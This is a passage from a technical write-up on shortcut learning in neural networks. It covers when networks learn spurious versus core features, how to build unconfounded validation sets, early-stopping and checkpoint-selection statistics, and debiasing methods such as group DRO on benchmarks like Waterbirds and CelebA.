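| Murali and colleagues | No minority examples | No, if the spurious feature is easier |

Much of the disagreement comes from how long training lasts. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem covers only the time the network would need to learn the core feature without the shortcut, and it requires the minority share to fall faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d grows. Qiu and colleagues trained for as long as the network took to learn the core feature. With a 1% minority and a 25-fold slowdown, a network could easily fail to learn the core feature in the time the theorem covers and still learn it later.

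LaBonte and Muthukumar also explain that the minority share matters because the spurious feature grows until the network's confidence in it matches how often the feature predicts the label correctly. With a 5% minority, the network reaches that level during training, and the spurious feature stops growing and can shrink, which lets the core feature grow. With a vanishing minority, that level is so high that the spurious feature is still growing when the allotted training time ends.

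A network trained on a fixed dataset is less likely to recover fully because it can memorize the minority examples first. Longer training then does not help, as with Puli and colleagues' model.

A network trained on fixed image data can recover after learning a shortcut first. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) used Colored-MNIST, in which the colour of a handwritten digit is the shortcut. The network learned colour rapidly, and the shape of the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise unrelated to the label increased the network's reliance on colour, and smaller batches reduced that reliance. The paper's theory attributes the batch effect to randomness in the updates, with full-batch training favouring the shortcut. The theory assumes that the network contains separate subnetworks for the two features and that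 each example mainly trains one of them, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory.

Sometimes a network learns neither feature clearly before the other. Qiu and colleagues also tested "staircase" features, which a network can learn one term at a time, and the network learned the core and spurious versions at the same time. The order was also unclear with photographs when the core task was telling cats from dogs and the spurious one was telling trucks from cars. In such cases early stopping can at best find a compromise, since no checkpoint uses one feature without the other.

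### Perfect confounding

Without minority examples, nothing in training pushes the network toward the weaker feature, so it keeps relying more on the stronger one. Suppose a language model has to separate code from prose, but all the training code is in Spanish (for instance, in its comments and names) and all the prose is in English. Language and type of text then predict the label equally well. After fine-tuning on such passages, the small language model Qwen3-1.7B classifies English code and Spanish prose by language.

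When this contest is repeated with 37 text features, in 663 pairs, each feature can be given a single strength score. The difference between two features' scores predicts which one the classifier will follow, much as chess ratings predict who will win. With scores fitted to all the other pairs, the prediction is correct for 92.4% of pairs under fine-tuning and 96.5% for linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. Language is among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice are among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect them is at particular risk of learning another feature that happens to accompany them.

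These strengths depend on the training method as much as on the feature. The rankings of features by strength under fine-tuning and probing correlate only weakly. A probe mostly relies on whichever feature shifts the average activations more, which resembles the role of scale in the two-feature model. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually makes a fine-tuned classifier rely on it more, but hardly affects a probe.

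For some pairs of features, the direction of the correlation affects which one the model learns. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedging, sad ones learns mood, but if the confident passages are sad and the hedging ones happy, it learns confidence. A published ranking can suggest which shortcuts to worry about, but it cannot replace a test on the actual data.

### A short test on disagreements

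The most direct test is to train the network briefly and see which label it predicts when the two features point to different labels, as they do in the minority groups of Waterbirds (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water). If the features always agree in the training data, the developer has to make or collect such examples. These must stay out of the training set, and there should be enough of each kind. With 100 examples of one kind, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

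The trial run should use the planned starting weights, loss, learning rate and batch size, since each can change the outcome. Two epochs will often be enough. A small image network that Yang and colleagues trained on coloured digits relied almost entirely on colour up to epoch 2, and the warning peaks that Murali and colleagues reported were visible by then. A pretrained network may learn most of the task within a fraction of an epoch, so the trial run should save several checkpoints during the first epoch.

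With two classes, accuracy on the disagreement examples is simply the share on which the network follows the core feature. Comparing it with accuracy on examples where the features agree helps to interpret it:

| Features agree | Features disagree | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | High on both kinds | The core feature came first |
| High | Low on both kinds | The spurious feature came first |
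| High | Near 50% on both kinds | The network uses both |
| Near 50% | Near 50% on both kinds | It has learned neither yet |
| High for one class only | High for that class only | It mostly predicts one class |

The last row is the reason to score the two kinds of disagreement separately. More than three-quarters of the Waterbirds training images are landbirds, so an early network may label almost every image "landbird". Like a network that relied on the background, it would get nearly every waterbird on land wrong, but it would get the landbirds on water right. Worst-group accuracy alone does not distinguish these two cases, and the 6.7% after one epoch could reflect some of each.

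The average log-odds that the network gives the correct label are also worth recording, because they can show a drift toward the spurious feature while accuracy is still flat, as the balanced loss did in setting 1.

If the network learns the core feature first, a good checkpoint already exists, and the remaining task is to stop training before the spurious feature overtakes the core one. If it learns the spurious feature first, more training will not help unless the data include minority examples. If they do, and the core feature is clear enough that a person could label the examples from it alone, a longer run is worth trying. Qiu and colleagues' factor suggests roughly five times the usual training time with a 5% minority and 25 times with a 1% minority, provided the network does not memorize the minority examples first.

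## Building a validation set that does not share the confounder

When the validation set is a random split of confounded data, relying on the shortcut improves the validation score just as it lowers the training loss, so early stopping usually selects the wrong checkpoint.

How strongly a set favours the shortcut depends on its share of minority examples, q. A checkpoint's accuracy on the set is

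accuracy = (1 − q)·(majority accuracy) + q·(minority accuracy)

One point of majority accuracy therefore counts as much as (1 − q)/q points of minority accuracy. With Waterbirds' training proportions (q = 5%), a checkpoint can gain one point on the majority, lose almost 19 on the minority and still be selected. At q = 20% the ratio is 4 to 1, and at 50% the two count equally.

A validation set can select the right checkpoint without being perfectly balanced. If q is the fraction of minority examples in the set, the background checkpoint from the earlier comparison scores 1 − q. The bird checkpoint scores 90% in every group, so it scores higher overall when q is above 10%. Real checkpoints mix the two features in different proportions, and ranking them correctly requires a set closer to balance.

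### Ways to build the set

| Method | Main cost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Collect counterexamples | Searching for rare cases | A known shortcut that has exceptions |
| Show each object with both values of the spurious attribute | Editing or staging the inputs | The edit changes nothing else that matters |
| Label groups, then reweight or subsample | A second label for each validation example | A known shortcut and no empty group |
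| Take data from another source | New task labels | The new source lacks the correlation |
| Infer groups from a trained model | Mostly computation | The model's errors reveal the shortcut |

Collecting counterexamples is slow when they are rare. The Waterbirds validation split has 133 images of waterbirds on land and 133 of waterbirds on water. Only 1.2% of the training images show a waterbird on land, so finding 133 at that rate would mean looking through about 11,400 images. Searching only the waterbirds, 5% of which are on land, would reduce that to about 2,660.

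A developer can also move existing examples out of the training set. MultiNLI's standard split puts about 90% of the sentence pairs in training. Sagawa and colleagues pooled the public data and reshuffled it into 50% training, 20% validation and 30% test so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups. This left fewer pairs for training. Natural counterexamples may also be unusual in other ways. If waterbirds on land are mostly sitting on nests, for instance, a low score on them may reflect their posture rather than the background.

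**Showing objects with both values of the confounder** avoids that problem. Sagawa and colleagues did this in part when they balanced the Waterbirds validation split, but each bird appears there only once. A stricter version would paste the same bird onto both backgrounds, so that only the background could explain a changed prediction. Sagawa and colleagues note that they could balance Waterbirds because they generate its images, but could not produce more examples of the rare groups in CelebA or MultiNLI.

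Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested for a shortcut in ImageNet, where many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. They overlaid a similar watermark on every validation image. A ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while its accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. But the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so most of the new errors were classes other than carton, perhaps because the watermark also hid or distorted part of the object. An edit that damages the core feature makes every checkpoint look worse, even one that does not rely on the shortcut.

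Some attributes resist editing altogether. Inserting "never" into the second sentence of a MultiNLI pair will often change the correct label.

**Labelling groups** lets the developer use the minority examples that a random split already contains. The developer can compute accuracy in each group and take the lowest, or give every group the same total weight and take the average. Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest also removes the correlation, but it discards data. None of these methods works under perfect confounding, because some groups then have no examples.

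The labels may not have to be exact. Sagawa and colleagues trained CelebA models with group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group and needs group labels in training. In those labels, they replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with standard training. These were training labels, so the result is only indirect evidence that a rough substitute would work for validation.

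Another option is to validate on out-of-distribution data, which requires no labels for the spurious attribute. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) chooses settings this way for two datasets, one of satellite images and one of tissue slides from several hospitals. The paper doesn't compare this with tuning on data from the original source, so the benefit is unknown.

Validation data from another source helps most when the correlation is an accident of sampling, as with one photographer's signature, and less when the correlation also holds outside the dataset. For example, other hospitals also treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so a model that detects drains would score well on their X-rays too.

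### Inferring groups without labels

In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) propose EVaLS, a method that needs no group labels. It uses an existing algorithm to split the validation examples into two sets, called environments, based on the outputs of a model from standard training. The algorithm looks for the split that maximizes the gradient of an environment's loss with respect to a scaling factor on the model's outputs. Larger outputs would lower the loss on examples where the shortcut works and raise it on examples where the shortcut fails. These effects cancel in a mixed environment, so the algorithm tends to separate the two kinds of example. EVaLS then divides each environment by class and scores a model by its lowest accuracy on any of the resulting sets.

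The separation is far from complete. Across the datasets with strong spurious correlations, the minority share within a class differs between the two environments by 28.7 percentage points on average. That difference can still be enough to tell the background checkpoint from the bird checkpoint. If minority examples made up 36% of one environment and 64% of the other, the background checkpoint would score only 36% in the second environment, while the bird checkpoint would score 90%.

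EVaLS uses these scores to tune last-layer retraining, which keeps a trained network's features and refits only its final linear layer on other data. Ghaznavi and colleagues also ran the same procedure with true group labels for selection:

| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.4% | 47.4% | 18.7% |
| Retraining, selected with inferred environments | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
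| Retraining, selected with true groups | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |

The last two rows differ by no more than the variation between runs. CelebA is the more convincing case, because Waterbirds' validation split already contains as many minority as majority examples. On MultiNLI and CivilComments, the spurious attribute predicts the label less strongly, and the environments' minority shares differed by only 1 or 2 points in the classes that Ghaznavi and colleagues discuss, so they did not apply the full method there.

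None of these experiments used inferred environments to choose a checkpoint from standard training. A developer who tries this should infer the environments once, from a separate training run, and score every checkpoint on the same ones. A model necessarily scores badly on an environment built from its own mistakes. Such an environment may also contain mislabelled or merely difficult examples, in which case a high score is weak evidence that a model avoids the shortcut.

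### What missing group labels cost

Idrissi and colleagues measured the effect of selecting models by average instead of worst-group validation accuracy. The figures below are worst-group test accuracies averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

| Training method | Selected with group labels | Selected without | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
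| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

When group labels are available for model selection, group DRO beats standard training by 7 points. Without group labels in the validation set, standard training loses more than twice that, and even the three methods that use group labels in training lose 10 to 17 points. These losses reflect the choice of learning rate, batch size and weight decay as well as the stopping epoch, so they overstate the effect of a poor stopping choice alone.

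*Just Train Twice* reports larger drops in worst-group accuracy for its own method, which trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one misclassified. When models are selected by average accuracy, the method's worst-group accuracy falls from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Standard training with models selected using group labels does better, at 72.6% and 47.2%.

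The Waterbirds figure is hard to interpret because "average" could mean a plain average over the balanced validation split, which is already unconfounded, or one that weights the groups by their training proportions, which would reintroduce the confounder. Neither *Just Train Twice* nor Idrissi and colleagues state which average they used for selection.

In *Just Train Twice*, standard training on Waterbirds correctly classifies 99.3% of landbirds on land, 73.3% of landbirds on water, 96.3% of waterbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. A plain average over the balanced test images would lie between 84.5% and 86.3%, but the paper reports 97.3%, which is the average weighted by each group's share of the training data. Model selection may have used the same weighting. If it did not, the Waterbirds loss comes from using an average that hides weak groups rather than from a confounded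 validation set. CelebA's official validation split is not balanced in this way, so the 40.5-point fall there is better evidence of the harm from confounding.

A few group labels recover much of the lost worst-group accuracy. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* combined average accuracy on all validation examples with worst-group accuracy on the small fraction that had group labels. For Just Train Twice on CelebA, worst-group test accuracy rose from 42.1% with no group labels to 68.3% with 2% of validation examples labelled and 80.5% with 5%. On Waterbirds, a much smaller dataset, it rose from 62.7% with no group labels to 77.3% with 5% labelled and 84.4% with 10%.

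### How many examples are enough

If a checkpoint's true accuracy in a group is p, its measured accuracy on n examples has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If the true accuracy is 85%, the standard error for each of the smallest Waterbirds validation groups, which have 133 images, is √(0.85 × 0.15/133), or 3.1 percentage points. With only 13 images, it is 9.9 points, and a single image changes the measured accuracy by 7.7 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images, and getting it down to 2 points takes about 320 per group.

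The size of the smallest group matters more than the total size of the validation set. The full Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images. A random split of that size with the training proportions would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land. Its standard error for that group would be 9.5 points, about the same as with one-tenth of the balanced set.

Reweighting doesn't add the missing information, but it uses more of the available data than subsampling does. If each group's accuracy is 85%, the equally weighted average of the four group accuracies has a standard error of 2.8 points in that skewed split. Subsampling every group to 14 images raises the standard error to 4.8 points. With 300 images in each group, it would be 1.0 point.

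The difference in accuracy between two checkpoints can be estimated more precisely than the accuracy of either one, because both are evaluated on the same images. Let d be the number of images, out of n, that only one of the two checkpoints classifies correctly. The standard error of the difference is then roughly √d/n. With d = 8 and n = 133, it is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 4.4 if each checkpoint were evaluated on a separate sample of 133 images.

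Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. If two groups of 133 images both have a true accuracy of 85%, the lower score will be about 1.7 points too low on average. With 13 images in each group, it will be 5.6 points too low on average.

*Just Train Twice* tested smaller validation sets directly, tuning its method on each and measuring worst-group accuracy on the full test set:

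| Share of validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One-fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One-tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One-twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

In the paper's numbers, the drop at one-twentieth of the validation set occurs on Waterbirds, not on CelebA as the caption states. One-tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 images, and one-twentieth has only six or seven images in each waterbird group.

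CelebA's smallest set has 993 images, and only about eight would be blond men at the training proportions. The standard error for that group is about 14 points, yet the selected model did as well as before. The identical results at the three larger sizes suggest that the same model was selected each time, probably by a wide margin. A small set is enough to reject a bad candidate when the others are 40 points better. Neighbouring checkpoints in one training run usually differ by much less, so early stopping needs more examples to choose between them.

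### More than one shortcut

Removing one correlation from a validation set can leave another in place. Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to study this. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, the background and an object beside the car each match the label 95% of the time, and neither matches in only 0.25% of the images. The validation set balances both attributes.

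If a developer balanced only the backgrounds, a checkpoint that used the object alone would still score 95%, ahead of one that used the car and was right 90% of the time. Early stopping would then favor the object shortcut instead of the background shortcut.

The network learns the background shortcut before the object shortcut. After one epoch of standard training, its predictions matched the background on 82.6% of the validation images and the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were between 71% and 72%. Accuracy on a validation set balanced only for background would rise both as the network relied less on the background and as it relied more on the object.

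Li and colleagues also compared choosing the stopping epoch with group labels for both shortcuts and with labels for only one. For standard training, the choice made almost no difference. With both sets of labels, accuracy was 97.6% on data with the training proportions but 28.4% when background and object were both unusual. With labels for one shortcut, accuracy in the latter case was about 29%. Better labels could not help because the run apparently had no good checkpoint to select. The result does not show that partial labels are sufficient, because the validation images were still balanced for both attributes when only one was labelled.

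Two classes and k two-valued shortcut attributes give 2^(k+1) groups, so as k grows, the rarest groups soon have too few examples to measure accuracy reliably. If the developer can generate the inputs, it is simpler to assign every attribute at random, independently of the label, and use average accuracy. Reliance on any of the shortcuts then lowers the score, even if some combinations have only a few examples.

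Coarse groups can also hide failures. On CivilComments, *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* added groups that combine two identities, such as toxic comments that mention both men and Christians, raising the number of groups from 16 to 72. Worst-group accuracy fell from 57.2% to 52.8% for standard training and from 70.0% to 63.0% for group DRO. Adding groups can never raise the minimum accuracy across groups, so part of this drop is automatic.

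### Unknown confounders

Balancing, editing and labelling all require someone to identify the shortcut first. *Just Train Twice* acknowledges this as a limitation of its own use of group labels. Sometimes a low score on an ordinary validation set hints at a shortcut. None of ImageNet's validation images of cartons has the watermark, and a ResNet-50 classified only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% over all classes. Heat maps of the training images then showed the network focusing on the watermark. If the validation images had also had the watermark, there would have been no low score to notice.

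Using labels for a known shortcut can even make model selection worse if there is a second shortcut. Ghaznavi and colleagues tested this with photographs placed above a small image of a digit or a piece of clothing, coloured red or green. The class label depended on the photograph. They treated the type of small image as the known shortcut and its colour as the unknown one. Selecting retrained last layers with inferred environments gave better worst-group accuracy over both shortcuts than selecting them with true labels for the known shortcut. Unlike those labels, the inferred environments could reflect colour.

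Li and colleagues, citing earlier theory, argue that no method can remove shortcuts without some prior assumption about them. Ghaznavi and colleagues accept that data alone do not identify a spurious feature, and aim only to correct what a trained model already relies on. Their method still assumes that the examples the model gets wrong are the ones where the shortcut fails. If those examples are hard for a reason unrelated to the shortcut, such as blur, selecting a model on the inferred environments will favor accuracy on blurred photographs and leave the shortcut untouched.

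## Running the stopping rule and reading the curves

Once an unconfounded validation set exists, the procedure takes six steps.

1. Before training, set aside part of the unconfounded data as a test set. No bird, patient or sentence template should appear in both parts.
2. Fix the maximum number of epochs and the learning-rate schedule.
3. Save checkpoints often, especially early on: for instance, ten in the first epoch and one per epoch after that.
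4. Score every checkpoint on the unconfounded validation set, recording accuracy and loss for each group.
5. Keep the checkpoint that does best on a measure chosen in advance, with a second measure to break ties.
6. Evaluate that checkpoint once on the test set and report every group's accuracy.

A developer who sees a disappointing test result and picks a different checkpoint is using the test set as a second validation set. Storage is rarely a reason to save fewer checkpoints. A ResNet-50 has about 24 million weights, so a hundred copies take up roughly 10 gigabytes.

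### What to monitor

Worst-group accuracy is the usual measure. The benchmark study *Change is Hard* (2023) mainly selects models by it, but uses worst-class accuracy instead when the validation set has no group labels. Worst-class accuracy is a workable substitute only on unconfounded data. On images with Waterbirds' training proportions, a classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of the waterbirds and 95% of the landbirds right, so its worst-class accuracy is 95%.

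Balanced accuracy, the average of the group accuracies, is less noisy than worst-group accuracy. With four groups of equal size and similar accuracy, its standard error is half that of a single group's accuracy. But it can hide a weak group. A checkpoint with group accuracies of 95%, 95%, 95% and 67% averages 88% and ranks above one that scores 86% in every group. Worst-group accuracy is the better choice if each group has a few hundred examples. With smaller groups, a developer can rank checkpoints by balanced accuracy and reject any with one group far below the others.

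Loss can reflect changes that accuracy doesn't. In setting 1 of the worked example, the balanced loss rose long before the accuracy fell. But loss can also rise while the model is still improving. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) divides the loss into calibration error, which comes from predicted probabilities that are too high or too low, and refinement error, which comes from failing to tell the classes apart. Once a network separates the training examples well, further training lowers the training loss mostly by making its predictions more confident. Each remaining mistake on new data then adds more to the loss, so the total can rise even if the network makes fewer mistakes.

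Suppose an early checkpoint gets 85% of a two-class validation set right and always gives its chosen class a probability of 85%. Its average cross-entropy is 0.423. A later checkpoint gets 90% right but always gives its chosen class a probability of 99%, and its loss is 0.470. Selecting by loss would keep the early checkpoint, even though it is less accurate.

Temperature scaling corrects this by multiplying the log-probabilities by one fitted number and renormalizing them, which changes the model's confidence but not its predicted classes. In the example, it lowers the later checkpoint's confidence to 90% and its loss to 0.325. Berta and colleagues recommend choosing the epoch by validation loss after this rescaling. In repeated runs on three image datasets, this method gave low test loss more consistently than choosing by raw loss or accuracy. Their results on small tabular datasets were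 noisier, which matters here because unconfounded sets are often small.

Rescaling the outputs can also help explain a rising balanced loss, provided the fit weights all groups equally. Rescaling removes overconfidence but not reliance on the shortcut. In setting 1, the balanced loss rose from 0.195 at its lowest point to 0.524 at the end. With the best rescaling at each point in training, it would still have risen from 0.191 to 0.442.

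### Halting early or choosing afterwards

Developers can use a validation measure to rank the checkpoints of a finished run or to decide when to end the run. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared the two uses on standard benchmarks without a deliberate confounder. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets for 20,000 epochs, and a ResNet-50 on two image datasets, recording validation and test scores at every epoch. They then used these scores to identify which checkpoint a developer would have kept after the full run and which after stopping with a patience of 20 epochs.

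They measured how far the kept checkpoint's test score fell below the best in the run, as a share of that best. The table gives the 95th percentile of this gap for networks trained with cross-entropy, so one case in twenty was worse. The macro-F1 score gives every class equal weight, however rare.

| Data and target metric | Chosen by loss, full run | Chosen by loss, halted | Chosen by target metric, full run | Chosen by target metric, halted |
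|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, accuracy | 12.5% | 17.1% | 10.4% | 19.8% |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | 31.2% | 33.5% | 17.1% | 43.4% |
| Images, accuracy | 18.3% | 18.3% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Images, macro-F1 | 21.0% | 21.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

With the full run available, choosing by the target metric gave the smaller gap in every row. On the tabular data, it became the worse choice when the metric also determined when to stop training. This is probably because accuracy and macro-F1 change in jumps on a small validation set, and the study did not count a tie as an improvement. The smallest datasets left only about 135 validation examples, so a run that was still improving could easily go 20 epochs without a new best score.

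No measure was best throughout. C-Loss limits how much one confident mistake can add to the loss. Validating with it on the images gave an accuracy gap of 1.6% under both procedures, which fits the calibration explanation.

The gaps overstate the avoidable loss, because the best of 20,000 test scores is partly due to luck. A patience of 20 epochs was also very short for runs of that length, and Apicella and colleagues did not vary it. Their results therefore show that stopping early can worsen test performance, but not by how much with a sensible patience.

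No single patience value suits every case. Hines and Hines (2026) point out in *ScoreStop* that the same patience behaves differently across datasets, sample sizes and losses. For boosted decision trees, they replace patience with a statistical test of whether the next update would still lower the validation loss.

When the data contains a shortcut, a short patience can also end the run just after an early dip in the balanced loss, long before the core feature takes over, as in setting 3. Training to the end and choosing a checkpoint afterwards avoids this. If the budget doesn't allow that, the developer can stop based on the balanced loss, with a long patience, and still choose among the saved checkpoints by worst-group accuracy.

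### Why a stopped run differs from a shorter one

Most training schedules lower the learning rate as the run proceeds. A common one follows a cosine curve from its peak η to zero over T steps:

η(t) = ½η(1 + cos(πt/T))

A tenth of the way through such a run, when the checkpoint is saved, the learning rate is still at 98% of its peak. A run planned to end there would have lowered the rate to zero. According to *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), a high rate moves the weights forward but keeps them oscillating, and the final decay damps the oscillation.

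In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in small language models. At intermediate points, a long cosine run had a clearly higher validation loss than separate runs tuned to end at those points. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports the same pattern. So an early checkpoint can look worse than its learned features would allow.

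Retraining with a schedule that ends at the best epoch may produce a different model. For small steps, progress along the training path depends on the sum of the learning rates, which corresponds to time in the worked example. The first tenth of a long cosine run covers almost twice as much time as a complete cosine run with that many steps. If the long run's checkpoint is at t = 4 in setting 3, past the crossing at 3.25, the shorter run ends at about t = 2, with minority accuracy still at zero.

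A safer approach is to keep the learning rate constant in the main run and, whenever a finished model is needed, copy the current state and lower the learning rate to zero on the copy. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using this method for a Japanese language model, so that the main run could continue unchanged. Meterez and colleagues avoided the decay altogether by averaging the weights over recent steps, and their results came close to those of separately tuned cosine runs at most training lengths.

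These experiments measured ordinary validation loss and involved no shortcut that the model had to avoid. A branch keeps learning from confounded data while its learning rate falls, and an average can include weights from after the model came to rely on the shortcut. Both therefore need to be scored on the unconfounded set, like any other checkpoint.

### The best of many noisy scores

The highest validation score usually overstates the checkpoint's true accuracy, because a checkpoint can be selected for a lucky error as well as for being a good model. Suppose 100 checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest score will be about 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy on average. For 10 checkpoints the figure is 1.5, and for 1,000 it is 3.2. With 133 images in a group and a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error is 3.1 points,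 so the best of 100 checkpoints would appear to be about 93% accurate.

Scores of checkpoints from one run are correlated because the checkpoints share most of their training history and are scored on the same images. An unusually easy set of images raises all their scores without affecting which one wins. If the errors of any two scores have correlation ρ, the winner's excess shrinks to 2.5 × √(1 − ρ) standard errors. If any two checkpoints differ in correctness on eight of the 133 images, ρ is about 0.76 and the winner's score is 3.8 points too high instead of 7.8.

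Trying several settings adds candidate checkpoints. Idrissi and colleagues allowed 50 random combinations of settings per method. At 360 epochs each on Waterbirds, that makes 18,000 candidates. If their errors were independent, the best-scoring candidate would look about four standard errors too good. A separate test set removes this bias because its errors didn't affect the choice. Averaging each score with those of neighbouring checkpoints makes a lucky spike less likely to be selected, but it can blur a short, genuine peak.

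### Four shapes of curve

The plots to look at are minority-group accuracy and balanced loss against training time.

**If worst-group accuracy peaks early and then declines**, early stopping can help, and the developer should keep the checkpoint at the peak. If the checkpoints around the peak are far apart, it is worth repeating that part of the run and saving more of them. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the classes in CelebA and CivilComments by sampling the rarer class more often or giving it more weight. Worst-group accuracy then collapsed during long training, and well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent this.

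They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the rarer class, such as CelebA's blond men, whose pictures the network sees repeatedly. A shortcut that overtakes the core feature produces a similar curve. Accuracy on the minority training examples helps distinguish the two, since it stays high if the network has memorized them and falls if the shortcut has taken over.

**A flat, low line.** If majority accuracy is high but minority accuracy never rises, none of the saved checkpoints relies mainly on the core feature, so changing the stopping metric or patience will not help. Saving checkpoints more often could reveal a brief good period that the first checkpoints missed, and training longer could reveal a late recovery like the one in setting 3. If minority accuracy still stays low, the training itself has to change. Low accuracy in every group suggests a different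 problem, since the network has not learned the shortcut either.

The run should continue until minority accuracy levels off, even if ordinary validation accuracy stopped improving long before. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned the language model BERT on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence usually follows from the first when the two share most of their words. Accuracy on ordinary validation pairs levelled off after about three epochs, but accuracy on HANS, a test set in which shared words are a poor guide to the answer, kept rising until about the tenth.

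The model was learning from rare counterexamples. Only 727 of the 393,000 training pairs had a second sentence that used only words from the first but did not follow from it. When Tu and colleagues removed the pairs that contradicted the shortcut most strongly, accuracy on HANS fell, but removing the same number of random pairs did not cause such a drop. Similarly, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) found in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* that vision transformers pretrained on a large dataset resisted shortcuts better because they generalized better from counterexamples. These models still made many errors when the training set contained few counterexamples.

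When a curve is noisy and has no clear peak, its highest point is weak evidence that its checkpoint is better than the others. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) saw large jumps between adjacent BERT checkpoints on a test of reasoning about numbers, while accuracy on ordinary validation data changed smoothly. Across ten runs, final accuracy on the number test had a standard deviation of 3.76 points, compared with the 0.33 points expected if the examples had varied independently.

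Almost all the variation came from examples changing together, because many followed the same template. The usual standard error formula assumes that examples are independent and can greatly underestimate the uncertainty when they aren't. Adding more sentences from the same templates wouldn't help much, so the developer needs more varied examples.

Zhou and colleagues still improved accuracy by using 80% of each special test set to select checkpoints and the rest for evaluation. Compared with selecting on ordinary validation data, this raised accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3% on HANS and from 41.1% to 48.2% on the number test. Results still varied widely between runs, so a noisy curve is also a reason to train several runs with different random seeds. If their smoothed curves have no peak in common, any checkpoint from the plateau will do, and its exact epoch means little.

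### Stopping without validation data

Some stopping rules use only the training data. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, halt training when the gradients are no larger than sampling noise would produce. For M training examples and D weights, let gₖ be the average gradient for weight k and sₖ² its variance across examples. Training stops when

(M/D) Σ gₖ²/sₖ² < 1

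The stopping rule treats the training set as a random sample from the population where the model will be used. A shortcut that works for 95% of the training examples produces a consistent gradient, which the rule counts as signal. Setting 1 has unlimited data and therefore no sampling noise, so training would continue to the end, where minority accuracy is zero.

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, count the training examples whose predictions change from one epoch to the next. They smooth this count and stop training at its first low point, because predictions become less stable when a network starts to fit mislabelled examples. But predictions based on a shortcut can also be stable. In the worked example, predictions settle almost immediately, so with a short patience the rule would keep whichever feature the network learned first,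 which is the bird in setting 1 and the background in settings 2 and 3.

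## How early stopping compares with debiasing methods on standard benchmarks

Debiasing methods change training by choosing which examples the model sees or how much each one counts. Researchers judge these methods by how much they raise worst-group accuracy over standard training. That gain depends heavily on how the researchers tuned the standard model and when they stopped training it. On Waterbirds, published worst-group accuracies for standard training range from 6.7% to 85.5%.

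### How the main methods work

Group subsampling is the simplest of the debiasing methods. Before training, the developer discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. The spurious attribute then carries no information about the label, but the method discards more than 95% of the data. Waterbirds shrinks from 4,795 images to 224, or 56 per group, and CelebA from 162,770 to 5,548.

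Group reweighting keeps all the data but samples it so that each group makes up an equal share of each batch (the examples used in one update) on average. One Waterbirds epoch then includes each waterbird on land about 21 times and leaves out about seven in ten of the landbirds on land. Subsampling and reweighting can also balance classes instead of groups. Balancing classes requires no group labels, but it leaves 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background.

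Group DRO minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where n_g is the number of examples in group g and the sum runs over that group. Sagawa and colleagues do this with a weight q_g for each group, all equal at the start. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a group at random, then an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant.
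3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Update the model on the example, with the step multiplied by the group's weight.

Suppose η is 0.1 and four groups have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0. If the losses stayed the same, ten draws from each group would move the weights from 25% each to 10%, 10%, 15% and 66%. In practice, the worst group's loss falls as training gives it more weight, and weight then shifts to whichever group then has the highest loss. An epoch takes less than 5% longer than in standard training.

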